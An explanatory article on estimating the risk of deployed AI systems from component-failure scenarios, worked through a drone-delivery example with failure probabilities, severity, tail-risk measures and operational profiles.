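# Estimating the risk of deployed AI systems from scenarios in which components fail

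## Component failures, scenarios and the nominal case

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in use usually combines a model with other components. A delivery drone depends on a camera, a satellite-positioning receiver, a battery, a radio link and several pieces of software, some of them trained on data. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model calls other software to carry out a task, relies on search engines, databases and filters. Any of these components can fail while the rest keep working. Scenario-conditioned risk estimation is a way to work out how much harm to expect from such a system, taking those failures into account. The analyst lists ways components could fail, judges how likely each one is, uses simulation, tests or experience to find out what tends to follow, and combines the results into an estimate.

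The phrase describes a family of methods and does not belong to any one standard. Engineers developed the oldest of these, probabilistic risk assessment, for nuclear power plants. It models accidents as sequences of failures, each with a probability. Resilience simulation simulates a disturbance to a system and records how much function the system loses and how soon it recovers. In fault injection, testers introduce a fault, in simulation or on a test system, and observe what happens. Research on AI reliability, the newest of the four, measures how often and in what ways learned models and agents go wrong over repeated use.

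### A drone loses its camera

Suppose a drone carries a parcel to a garden and uses a downward-facing camera to find a clear spot to land. The connector behind the camera has a hairline crack. That crack is a fault, an abnormal condition in a component, and it may have no effect for months. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard vocabulary for computer engineers, calls such a fault dormant. The fault becomes active when it produces an error, which the paper defines as a part of the system's state that could lead to a failure. When vibration opens the crack and the images stop, the camera has failed, because it no longer does what the drone needs from it.

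How a camera fails matters as much as whether it fails. If it stops sending images, the failure is fairly benign, because the flight software can detect it at once. The camera might instead keep sending its last good frame, so that the software still receives a picture of an empty lawn while a child walks onto it. Or the images might arrive two seconds late, which is harmless at cruising height but dangerous just above the ground.

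The hazard here is a drone descending with no means of detecting people underneath. A hazard is a source of danger, and it can exist without anyone coming to harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. An incident is an event in which the system causes a defined kind of harm, such as an injury to a person on the ground. The analyst has to define the harm beforehand, because the same flights would produce more incidents if a smashed greenhouse also counted.

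Plenty can happen between the failure and the incident, and much of it is good. The drone may climb and fly home on satellite positioning. A second sensor may take over. Or it may come down blind on a lawn that happens to be empty, which is luck, but still not an incident. Avižienis and colleagues observe that many errors never reach a system's outward behaviour at all, and that a partial failure can leave a system in a degraded mode that still provides some of the services its users need. European law on driverless vehicles builds in the same allowance. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the failure of a vehicle component may lead to emergency operation or to perfectly normal operation, depending on whether the vehicle keeps to a minimum level of safety. (The converse holds too, since a drone in flawless order can still land on somebody.)

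Official documents use these words differently. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a paper for the US Department of Transportation (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), defines an AI function as a mathematical function such as classification or regression, an AI component as the software or hardware that implements such a function, and an AI-enabled system as one that combines AI components with others, such as sensors and actuators, to achieve a complex task. On these definitions, the program that picks the landing spot is an AI component, the camera is not, and the drone as a whole is an AI-enabled system. A risk estimate has to cover every part the drone depends on, so "component" needs the wider sense, which includes the camera, the radio link and any monitor or safeguard.

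The word "fault" is more likely to cause confusion. Yu and colleagues define it as a hazardous event in which some element of the system operates in an undesired way, which is close to what European law calls a failure. The European Commission defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of a component's intended behaviour. The European usage suits risk estimation better because the condition and the event can have very different frequencies. For example, cracked connectors might be common in a fleet even if blackouts in flight are rare. The European definition of failure fits learned models less well, since a model that returns a confident wrong label has not obviously ended its intended behaviour. The regulation has a broader term, "malfunctioning behaviour", which also covers unintended behaviour, and the failure modes of any component that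 contains a learned model should include plausible wrong outputs.

### The nominal case

The nominal case is operation with every component working to specification. Most of the familiar figures about AI systems describe it, such as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly, the share of tasks that an agent completes when every tool responds, and the number of crashes per million simulated miles with all sensors healthy. These figures are useful, but they apply only when nothing has broken. By contrast, a crash rate from a fleet on public roads mixes the nominal case with whatever failures occurred during the period, since vehicles in service do break.

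Testers have good reasons to work this way. Nominal testing is inexpensive because it requires only a working system and a set of situations, with no inventory of failure modes or equipment for causing failures. It is repeatable, because the same test set gives much the same score each time. It also allows comparison between rival designs. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, sees this as the value of driving scenarios, which address how a transport system performs whatever its design or technology. A test of failures cannot be neutral in that way, because the list of failures depends on the design. A car without a laser range sensor cannot lose one, so it needs a different set of tests from a car that has one.

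Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a piece of software has a given property, but *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, finds that such methods do not scale to large neural networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing for these models, including tests that estimate error rates. The results are essential because a well-maintained system operates in the nominal case most of the time, and a risk estimate that left out the harm done there would be badly wrong.

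A nominal score doesn't show how a system behaves when a component fails. Suppose two drones find a safe landing spot equally often, but only one has a second sensor and a tested routine for flying home if its camera fails. The other would continue its descent. No nominal test would distinguish them. Their nominal score measures neither reliability nor resilience, which Yu and colleagues treat as distinct. Reliability is about keeping the rate of failures below some threshold, while resilience is about mitigating hazards as they arise and restoring key functions soon afterwards. Yu and colleagues warn against treating one such perspective as a substitute for another.

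Sources differ on whether a missed detection counts as a component failure. According to the National Academies, perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, because images are ambiguous in rain or low light, training data have gaps and labelling mistakes, and the models do worse on uncommon cases. A classifier that is working properly will therefore sometimes miss a person. The European Commission classifies missed detections under operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without any system fault. Yu and colleagues lean towards calling them failures, reasoning that a learned component has a failure probability in a sense that traditional software does not, because its performance is statistical.

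The analyst can draw the line in either place, provided they count each miss only once. If the nominal case means working to specification, it covers misses at the rate the specification allows, and the nominal score already includes them. A failure is something beyond that, such as mud on the lens or a faulty update that raises the miss rate tenfold. This convention assumes that the specification states a tolerable error rate. That is often optimistic for learned components, because much of their specification comes from data and, as the National Academies point out, the data never cover every possible input.

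### The risk triplet and the failure scenario

Bringing failures back into the assessment takes some structure, and the usual one comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each line of the answer is a triplet

(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)

in which *sᵢ* describes a scenario, *pᵢ* is its probability and *xᵢ* measures the damage. The risk, on their definition, is the whole set of triplets. Yu and colleagues define risk more narrowly as the overall expected harm from a hazard or set of hazards, a single quantity that combines probability with severity. Kaplan and Garrick thought that a single number gives away too much.

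In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) still call the triplet the foundation of quantitative risk analysis in engineering, but they criticise it for implying that analysts can reliably enumerate the consequences and for covering only some of what matters about a risk. For example, people also care whether they had any say in the activity, and a household under a drone route may have had none. That is a fair objection to using the triplet alone to decide whether to fly, but the triplet is still useful for the narrower task of estimating how often people will get hurt.

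A failure scenario describes "what can go wrong" in five parts: a component, a failure mode, a time, a place and a situation. For example, the drone's downward camera (component) stops sending images (mode) eight seconds before touchdown (time) above a front garden (place), in light rain, with a child on the path (situation). If the same blackout happened mid-route, the drone would have minutes in which to turn back. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes scenarios as combinations of events that lead to a system failure, including technical failures, human actions and external events that affect the whole system at once. It also shows why the description must include the surroundings, since the consequences of a reactor accident depend on how much radioactive material escapes, the weather that carries it and who is in the area it can reach.

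The list would be endless if every difference in these five particulars made a new scenario, since a failure eight seconds before touchdown would be separate from one at nine seconds. In practice each entry stands for a class of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. They require that the classes not overlap, so that the same event never appears twice. Paté-Cornell adds that further detail would make the number of scenarios uncontrollable and might bring no useful information. An analyst might therefore settle on "camera silent during final descent over an occupied garden". How broad to make each class is a matter of judgement, but "camera fails" would cover both a harmless blackout at cruising height and a deadly one at three metres, and no single consequence describes both.

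"Scenario" has at least two other meanings in the literature on automated vehicles. The first is a traffic situation that a fully working vehicle has to handle. The European Commission uses "scenario" for any sequence or combination of situations used to assess safety requirements, and distinguishes three types. Nominal traffic scenarios are the foreseeable, non-critical encounters of ordinary driving. Critical scenarios involve rare or adverse conditions, such as heavy rain or sun glare in a camera, and can arise even when every part of the car works. Only failure scenarios begin with a component failure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March 2026, did not change these definitions.

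In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The accompanying *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, likewise treats performance in nominal, critical and failure situations separately. A car may therefore pass many "scenario-based tests" without anyone having disabled a sensor. DGITM calls the driving-scenario approach complementary to the analysis of malfunctions, which seems right.

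The other meaning of "scenario" is a story about the future. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), sets out three scenarios for automated vehicles in Europe, ranging from European leadership to dependence on foreign technology. They help legislators think about policy, but a camera's failure rate cannot be attached to any of them.

### Rates, units and conditional probabilities

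A risk estimate needs an exposure unit, which is the unit of use over which an analyst counts risk, such as a flight, a mile, an hour or an agent task. Paté-Cornell has analysts compute the probabilities of scenarios per unit of time or per operation. The choice of unit can make a system look safer. For example, a drone lands once per flight regardless of distance, so if most of the danger lies in landing, a per-mile figure will make long routes look safer than short ones.

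A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a component per unit of operating time or use. Yu and colleagues similarly define a rate as an expected number of occurrences over a given duration. Unlike a probability, a rate can exceed one. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera fails once in 10,000 flying hours and a delivery takes fifteen minutes, which gives one failure in 40,000 flights. An operator with a million flights a year should then expect about 25 camera failures a year.

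To estimate injuries from those 25 failures, the analyst also needs the conditional incident probability, which is the probability of an incident given that a particular failure scenario has occurred. If the camera fails during final descent over an occupied garden on 1,000 flights, and 20 of those flights injure someone, the conditional incident probability is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This differs from the share of injuries in which the camera had failed, which is the figure that accident files tend to provide because they start from the injuries.

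No operator will have 1,000 such flights on record. Kaplan and Garrick deal with this by separating frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they treat as a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. To give the probability scale a common meaning, they use a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. An analyst who puts the conditional incident probability at 2% is as confident that an injury would occur if the camera went dark over that garden as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 20 or lower while blindfolded.

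## Calculating risk from failure scenarios

An analyst can turn a list of failure scenarios into a single incident probability with the law of total probability, a basic rule for combining conditional probabilities. The rule needs a set of classes such that every flight falls into one and only one of them. Here, one class holds the flights on which nothing fails, and each failure scenario has a class of its own. The analyst multiplies the probability of each class by the probability of an incident within it, then adds the products:

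*R* = *p*₀*q*₀ + Σ *pᵢqᵢ*

*R* is the probability of an incident per exposure unit. In the first term, *p*₀ is the probability of the nominal case, in which no component fails, and *q*₀ is the probability of an incident in that case. In the sum, *pᵢ* is the probability of failure scenario *i*, as in the triplet, and *qᵢ* is the probability of an incident given that scenario.

### A drone flight over three kinds of ground

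In an example with invented figures, a drone flies for 30 minutes, spending the first ten over a depot, the next fifteen over farmland and the last five over a town. Its camera is much less reliable than the one in the earlier illustration. It fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failure is equally likely at every minute. A failure injures someone with probability 0.001 over the depot, 0.0001 over farmland and 0.02 over the town. When nothing fails, the drone injures someone on one flight in two million, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

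| Class of flight | Probability of the class | Injury probability within it | Injuries per ten million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fails over the depot | 0.000333 | 0.001 | 3.33 |
| Camera fails over farmland | 0.000500 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| Camera fails over the town | 0.000167 | 0.02 | 33.33 |
| No failure | 0.999 | 0.0000005 | 5.00 |
| All flights | 1 | | 42.16 |

The failure scenarios add 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ to the injury probability, which brings the total to about 4.22 × 10⁻⁶, or one injury in 237,000 flights. That is 8.4 times the nominal probability. The drone spends a sixth of its time over the town, but the town accounts for 90% of the risk from failures.

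Strictly speaking, *qᵢ* should also include injuries that happen before the camera fails on the same flight. A simulation that starts at the moment of failure misses these, but they add only about 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁷, a negligible amount.

Some definitions of risk don't include the conditional probability as a separate term. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for the conditions in which they will operate, defines risk as the product of the possible severity and the probability of the failure. The paper's example is a railway system that has to detect people on the tracks. Omitting the conditional probability changes the risk estimate little there if nearly every miss ends in a collision. The same omission would mislead the drone's operator. If severity were equal everywhere, farmland would appear to be the most dangerous part of the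 route because half of all camera failures happen there, but it accounts for about 1% of the injuries that follow a failure.

Keeping the classes separate takes care when several components can fail. If the list has one entry for the camera and another for the radio link, a flight on which both fail belongs to both entries. Power-grid engineers avoid this by giving double failures their own scenarios. The method in *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) multiplies the frequency of each scenario by its severity, both for the loss of a single line, transformer or generator and for the loss of a pair. It then gives each component an index, which is the sum of these products over every scenario in which that component fails. The index is useful for ranking components, but adding up the indices would not give the risk of the whole grid, because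 it would count each double failure twice.

The risk from double failures is often negligible, but only if the components fail independently. Suppose the drone's radio link also fails on one flight in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide on one flight in a million, and even a 10% chance of injury on those flights would add only 10⁻⁷, about 2% of the total. But if both components draw power from the same worn cable and fail together on one flight in 10,000, the same 10% chance adds 10⁻⁵, more than twice the table's total. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* therefore uses separate estimates only for independent causes of failure. For dependent causes, it suggests Markov models, which describe a system as moving between states, with a probability for each move.

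### When the nominal figure is enough

The nominal figure suffices when the failure sum is small beside it. Let *P*(*F*) be the probability that any failure occurs on a flight, and *q̄* the average conditional incident probability across those failures. The formula then becomes

*R* / *q*₀ = 1 + *P*(*F*) × (*q̄* / *q*₀ − 1)

A camera failure makes this drone about 7,400 times as dangerous as usual, averaged over the route. The camera fails once in 1,000 flights, so failures add about 7.4 times the nominal risk. An operator who could tolerate an error of 10% could ignore camera failures only if they happened no more than once in about 74,000 flights. Even a rate of once in 40,000 flights, as in the earlier illustration, would add 19% to the nominal risk.

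Applying the test seems to require the conditional probabilities that the analyst hoped to avoid estimating, but a crude bound sometimes makes them unnecessary. No conditional probability can exceed one, so if the failure probability is less than a tenth of the nominal incident probability, failures cannot add more than a tenth to the risk, whatever happens after them. This drone could not meet that condition, because its camera would have to fail less than once in 20 million flights. But suppose a language-model agent causes some defined harm on one task in 100 when all its tools work, and a tool fails on one task in 1,000. Even if every tool failure led to harm, the total would rise by only about 10%, so the agent's developers should probably worry about the nominal case first.

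Component failures therefore matter most for systems that are very safe when they work. As nominal performance improves, these failures account for a larger share of the remaining risk, so a nominal assessment that was good enough for an early version may not be for its successor.

The breakdown also helps the operator decide what to fix. Halving the drone's nominal injury probability, perhaps with a better-trained landing model, would cut the total by only 6%. Halving the camera's failure probability would cut it by 44%. Rerouting the drone so that it spends half of its current time over the town above farmland instead would cut it by 39%, with no change to the drone itself.

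### Failures spread over time

Three kinds of ground make a coarse map. The danger below a drone rises gradually as the houses get closer together, and a failure is worse at some heights than at others. The continuous form of the calculation lets the conditional incident probability vary from moment to moment. Let λ(*t*) be the failure rate at time *t* for a camera that has worked until then, and *q*(*t*) the probability of an incident if the camera fails at that time. For a flight of length *T*,

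*R* = *G*(*T*) *q*₀ + ∫₀ᵀ λ(*t*) *G*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

*G*(*t*) is the survival factor, the probability that the camera is still working at time *t*:

*G*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(*u*) d*u*)

The integral has to include the probability that the camera has not yet failed. Each slice of the integral covers the flights on which the camera first fails during a particular short interval, so the camera must have worked until then.

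For rare failures the survival factor stays so close to one that analysts can drop it. The drone's camera has a failure rate of 0.001/30, or about 0.000033 per minute, and *G* never falls below 0.999. Without the factor, the integral splits into three simple pieces:

0.000033 × (10 × 0.001 + 15 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.02) ≈ 3.72 × 10⁻⁶

This matches the sum in the table. The shortcut overstates the failure part, but the error as a share of the simplified figure cannot exceed the probability of a failure during the flight, which is 0.1% here.

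Dropping the survival factor is inaccurate when failures are frequent. Suppose a cheap sensor fails at a rate that averages 0.5 failures per flight. Only about 66% of the sensors still work when the drone reaches the town, and 61% when it lands, so this shortcut would overstate the risk of a first failure over the town by more than half. If the sensor can recover and fail again, the simplified integral approximates the expected number of incidents per flight rather than the probability of having one.

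*Foundational Concepts in Simulation-Based Resilience Analysis and Design*, a short paper by Hulse from NASA's Ames Research Center, also integrates over time. It calculates the loss for one scenario by integrating a quantity of interest from the scenario's beginning to its end. Risk is then the expected loss over all the uncertain scenarios. Hulse's integral covers what happens during a scenario, including the drone's response to the failure, whereas the integral above covers the moments at which the failure could begin. A full simulation covers both. It starts a failure at some moment and follows the drone until the flight ends, and the outcome contributes to the estimate of *q*(*t*) for that moment. The choice of moments can introduce errors, and the drone's fallback behaviour can change *q*(*t*) a great deal, but the formula stays the same.

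The danger to a car depends on traffic, which keeps changing, so nobody can write down *q*(*t*) for a trip in advance. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a car as moving at random between eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is inside an intersection, whether it is driving fast or slowly, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The team estimated how often cars move from each state to the next from recordings of human drivers. In the model, an accident requires a hazard on the road, so a perception failure on an empty stretch can't cause one. Under the model's rates, a car that overlooks a hazard while driving fast outside an intersection has 0.8 seconds on average before it either has an accident or notices the hazard late, compared with 2.9 seconds when driving slowly in an intersection.

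Some hazards that the car fails to detect pass without a crash. The car can also crash after detecting a hazard in time, and if nothing in the car has failed, that crash belongs to the nominal term. Popov and colleagues end each simulated drive at the first accident because a car that has crashed is no longer exposed to later hazards. The drone formula includes a survival factor for much the same reason.

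### Adding severity

So far an injury has counted as an injury, whether a bruise or a fractured skull. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether the evidence about an AI system justifies its deployment, includes severity through this identity:

E[*L*] = P(*F* | *A*) × P(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*, *F*, *A*]

The left-hand side is the expected loss from failures per exposure unit. *A* is the system as configured, meaning the model with its tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings. *F* is a failure of a stated kind, *H* is the event that the failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and *S* is the severity of the harm. The first two factors correspond to *pᵢ* and *qᵢ*, and the third is new. Srivastava credits the decomposition to Srivastava and Sah (2026), *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, where *A* is the level of automation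 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The identity follows from the rules of conditional probability, so it is true whenever its terms are well defined. For that, the kind of failure, the exposure unit and period, and the definition of harm must all be fixed. Severity must also be measurable on a scale where twice the number means twice the harm, such as money or hours of outage. Srivastava declines to put damage to a company's reputation on such a scale and assesses it separately.

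Srivastava and Sah need stronger assumptions. They assume that harm never occurs without a failure, which removes the nominal term. This would leave out 12% of the injuries in the drone example, and it could leave out nearly all the harm from a system whose components rarely fail, unless the analyst counted every bad output as a failure. Their examples of failures do include "edge cases", which suggests they use the word broadly. Srivastava addresses the problem by accounting separately for harm from behaviour that meets every requirement and for harm from misuse.

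The other strong assumption is that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may not hold. A firm might test a fully automatic system more thoroughly because nobody will check its output, or it might trust the automation and test less. Srivastava avoids the assumption by estimating all three factors for one configuration.

Severity can change the drone's figures considerably. Suppose an injury costs $10,000 on average when the drone is working, because it touches down slowly, and $50,000 after a camera failure, because the drone cannot see the person underneath and does not slow down. The failures then cost about 18.6 cents per flight and nominal operation about half a cent. The total is 38 times the nominal cost, although there are only 8.4 times as many injuries as in nominal operation alone. Applying the $10,000 average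 to every injury would put the total at about four cents.

Safeguards can change the average severity as well. In an invented example, Srivastava compares three configurations of an agent. Without an independent safeguard, the agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of those failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units, for an expected loss of 1.92 per session. With a separate check on the size of the agent's actions, only 1% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss drops to 0.028. But the average harm rises to 70 units, because the cases that get past the check tend to be the larger ones. In the third configuration, the agent also has less authority to act, and the expected loss is 0.009.

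A lending example in Srivastava and Sah, also with invented figures, applies the same arithmetic to human review. An AI system mishandles 3% of credit applications, and each harmful case costs the lender $50,000. With almost no human oversight, 85% of the failures take effect, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application. With human reviewers who catch 85% of the failures, it is $225. The paper explicitly assumes that every failure that takes effect is harmful. This assumption makes the second factor easier to measure, since a lender can count the bad decisions that got past its reviewers. But it would greatly overstate the risk from a drone, because most of its blind descents end on empty ground.

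Srivastava and Sah also argue that organisations tend to spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Halving either of the first two factors halves the expected loss, so the better investment depends on what each improvement costs, and the paper has no data on those costs.

### Rare, large losses

The figure of 19 cents per flight is an average. Almost every flight costs nothing, and a few cost tens of thousands of dollars. An operator with a million flights a year can accept this variation because injuries occur at a fairly steady rate and its budget can cover them. An expected value is much less informative when a single event could destroy the organisation.

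On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated dormant code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The loss nearly exhausted its capital, and another company later acquired it. Srivastava and Sah use the case to illustrate their formula. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure does harm. They multiply these figures by the probability of failure, set the result equal to the $440 million loss, and conclude that the probability of failure was about 0.98 per deployment.

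This confuses a loss that occurred with an expected loss. If only one deployment in 1,000 went wrong in that way, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 0.9 × $500 million, or $450,000 per deployment, but the loss when one did go wrong would still be hundreds of millions of dollars. A single disaster is compatible with both probabilities. An executive at such a firm who saw only the $450,000 figure might consider it an ordinary business cost.

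Risk managers in finance have two common measures for the part of the picture that an average hides. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using both for AI systems. Value at risk is a threshold. At a confidence level α, such as 95%, it is the smallest amount that the loss *L* stays at or below with probability at least α:

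VaR_α(*L*) = min{*x* : P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ α}

Average value at risk, which Perrier calls expected shortfall, is the mean loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

AVaR_α(*L*) = (1 / (1 − α)) ∫_α¹ VaR_u(*L*) d*u*

Value at risk does not measure how large losses are beyond the threshold. In the version of the Knight Capital scenario with one failure in 1,000 deployments, the chance of a large loss is 0.09% per deployment, so the value at risk is zero at both the 95% and 99% levels. The average value at risk at 99% is $45 million, which would at least have drawn attention to the risk.

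The drone operator can expect 4.2 injuries a year from a million flights. If the flights are independent of one another, the 95% value at risk is eight injuries a year and the average value at risk is about nine. These two figures are close because independent accidents rarely cluster. A faulty software update that disabled the camera on every drone in the fleet could cause many accidents at once. Srivastava points out that expected losses add up correctly whether or not the events are independent, but that dependence affects everything beyond the mean. If nobody can defend a probability distribution for the losses, Srivastava recommends replacing the tail figures with the stressed loss, which is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. The faulty update would be a natural scenario to use, and the analyst would not need to estimate its probability.

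Analysts can also calculate a tail risk measure conditional on a failure. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calculates average value at risk for one agent given that another agent's state lies in a specified range. For a group of drones flying together, this would estimate how far off course a second drone might go in its worst cases once the first had gone off course.

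### A warehouse with human and robotic picking

Perrier applies the two measures to a hypothetical supply chain with three stages. The company forecasts demand, picks the goods from the shelves of a warehouse, and delivers them. In the baseline people do the picking, which takes ten units of time on average. In the second version a robotic system replaces them and leaves the other stages alone. Its usual average is eight units, but on 2% of occasions something goes badly wrong and the time comes from a distribution with a heavy tail, in which extreme delays are much more likely than usual. This is the law of total probability again, applied to a whole distribution of losses:

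*F*(*t*) = (1 − ε) *F*_normal(*t*) + ε *F*_extreme(*t*)

Here *F*(*t*) is the probability that picking takes no longer than *t*, and ε is the 2%. A third version uses AI at all three stages.

Perrier connects the stages in two ways. The first uses a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, so that a poor forecast tends to come with slow picking. The second uses a Markov chain in which each stage can be operational, in minor failure or in major failure. Repeated random simulation then gives a distribution for the total, with higher numbers being worse.

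| Model and version | Mean | 95% value at risk | 95% average value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, human picking | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula, robotic picking | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula, AI at all stages | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain, human picking | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain, robotic picking | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain, AI at all stages | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

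Robotic picking reduces the average value at risk by 11% in the copula model but raises it by 28% in the Markov model. Whether the robots appear to make bad days worse therefore depends on how the analyst links the stages. Perrier concludes that adopting AI typically lowers the mean and makes the tail heavier, but of the four comparisons with the baseline, only AI at all stages in the copula model shows both effects. The mean rises in both Markov comparisons.

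The same copula case is a good argument for reporting more than value at risk. With AI at every stage, the 95% value at risk falls from 42.84 to 30.58, so the system looks safer, but the average value at risk rises from 50.45 to 63.09. Failures that occur only 2% of the time can lie almost entirely beyond a 95% threshold, where value at risk doesn't measure them.

The numbers deserve little weight because all the inputs are hypothetical and the copula model's total adds the forecasting error, a percentage, to the picking and delivery times. A forecast that is 20% too low would therefore cancel out 20 units of delay. Forecasting error also has a standard deviation of 15, compared with about 4.5 for human picking times, so most of the spread in the baseline comes from forecasting, which the picking robots do not affect.

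## Estimating how often components fail

The drone calculations used an assumed camera failure rate of one flight in 1,000. A real operator would have to estimate that rate from service records, tests or the judgement of people who know the equipment, and each of these can be misleading. The right method also depends on the component, because a camera fails when something in it breaks, whereas a learned model can fail even when nothing is broken.

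### Hardware and the constant failure rate

The usual estimate of a hardware failure rate is the number of failures divided by the operating time. If a fleet of drones has flown 100,000 hours and ten cameras have failed, the estimated rate is one failure in 10,000 hours. Ten failures is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about one failure in 21,000 hours to one in 5,400 if the failures were independent. A fleet with no failures in the same number of hours would give an estimate of zero, which should not go into a risk calculation. The 95% upper limit in that case is about three failures per 100,000 hours.

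Dividing failures by total hours assumes a constant failure rate, so that a camera that has flown 2,000 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. But hardware tends to fail more often early on, because of manufacturing defects, and late in life, because of wear. A thousand cameras that have flown 100 hours each and ten cameras that have flown 10,000 hours each both give 100,000 hours of data, but the first group provides almost no evidence about wear. An operator with a young fleet could therefore underestimate how often the same cameras will fail three years from now. Estimating a separate rate for each age band would help, but each estimate would be based on fewer failures.

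Records can also overcount or undercount failures. A maintenance log that lists cracked connectors replaced on the ground counts faults, and treating these as failures could overstate the failure rate many times over. Records are likely to undercount cases where a camera keeps sending its last good frame, because pilots report a blank screen but may not notice a frozen picture of a lawn. The most dangerous failure mode may therefore also be the one most often missing from the records.

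### Learned components and the operational profile

A learned model does not wear out, and if it receives the same image twice it will usually give the same answer twice. It errs on particular inputs. Its failure probability therefore depends on how often those inputs turn up, which is a fact about where people use the model as much as about the model itself. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations that a system meets in use, and the overall failure probability is an average over it:

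*p* = Σ *π*(*s*) *p*(*s*)

Here *π*(*s*) is the share of uses that take place in situation *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of failure in that situation.

Suppose the drone's landing model misses a person 1% of the time in clear weather and 10% of the time in rain. Where it rains on a tenth of flights, the average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If the operator expands to a region where it rains on four flights in ten, the average rises to 4.6%, although nobody has touched the drone or its software. (The same averaging applies whether the operator counts these misses as failures or as part of the nominal case.)

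The mix of situations in a test matters for the same reason. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and whose developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the true figure is 90.7%, and either tester could have found it by weighting the cat and dog results in that ratio. Analysts can reuse old test results by reweighting them in this way, but this also changes the margin of error. If only five of the old tests took place in fog and fog now carries a large weight, most of the error will come from those five tests.

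The profile of a railway can't be looked up as the ratio of cats to dogs can. The railway model in the same paper covers weather, track, signals and road crossings, and a full table of conditional probabilities for their combinations would be too large to maintain. Instead, the modeller states how common each feature is by itself, such as the share of days with strong wind, and then uses simple functions to describe the main dependencies, such as lower temperatures in winter. An algorithm fills in the joint distribution. The modeller should keep subdividing the situations until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, although according to the paper this is hardly possible to do systematically.

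Once there is a profile to draw test cases from, standard statistics gives the number of tests required. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 1,000 and the system actually fails half as often. The paper's formula gives about 31,500 representative tests for a 5% chance of rejecting this system and a 5% chance of accepting one that just misses the requirement. For a system that must detect 99.9999% of people on the track, the same calculation gives about 31.5 million tests, which is why the paper recommends combining the method with simulation.

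An average failure rate can also meet a requirement while one group of people bears nearly all the risk. In the paper's example, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in ten billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people, which averages to roughly the permitted rate if the two groups are equally common. The paper proposes testing the requirement within each group.

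### Situations with little evidence

Some situations appear only a few times in any test set. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the evidence for each situation separate and records how little there is.

The analyst begins by dividing the operating conditions into situations. With rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, there are eight. For each one the method keeps a "guarantee", an estimate of the probability that the component behaves safely there. If the record for a situation contains *r* successes and *f* failures, the method calculates

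belief = *r* / (*r* + *f* + 2)

disbelief = *f* / (*r* + *f* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *f* + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one. The expected success probability is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate, which is the success probability assumed before any evidence arrives and is a half by default. The notation comes from subjective logic, a system for reasoning with opinions that include a measure of uncertainty, but the arithmetic is the same as in an ordinary Bayesian estimate, which updates a starting estimate as observations come in.

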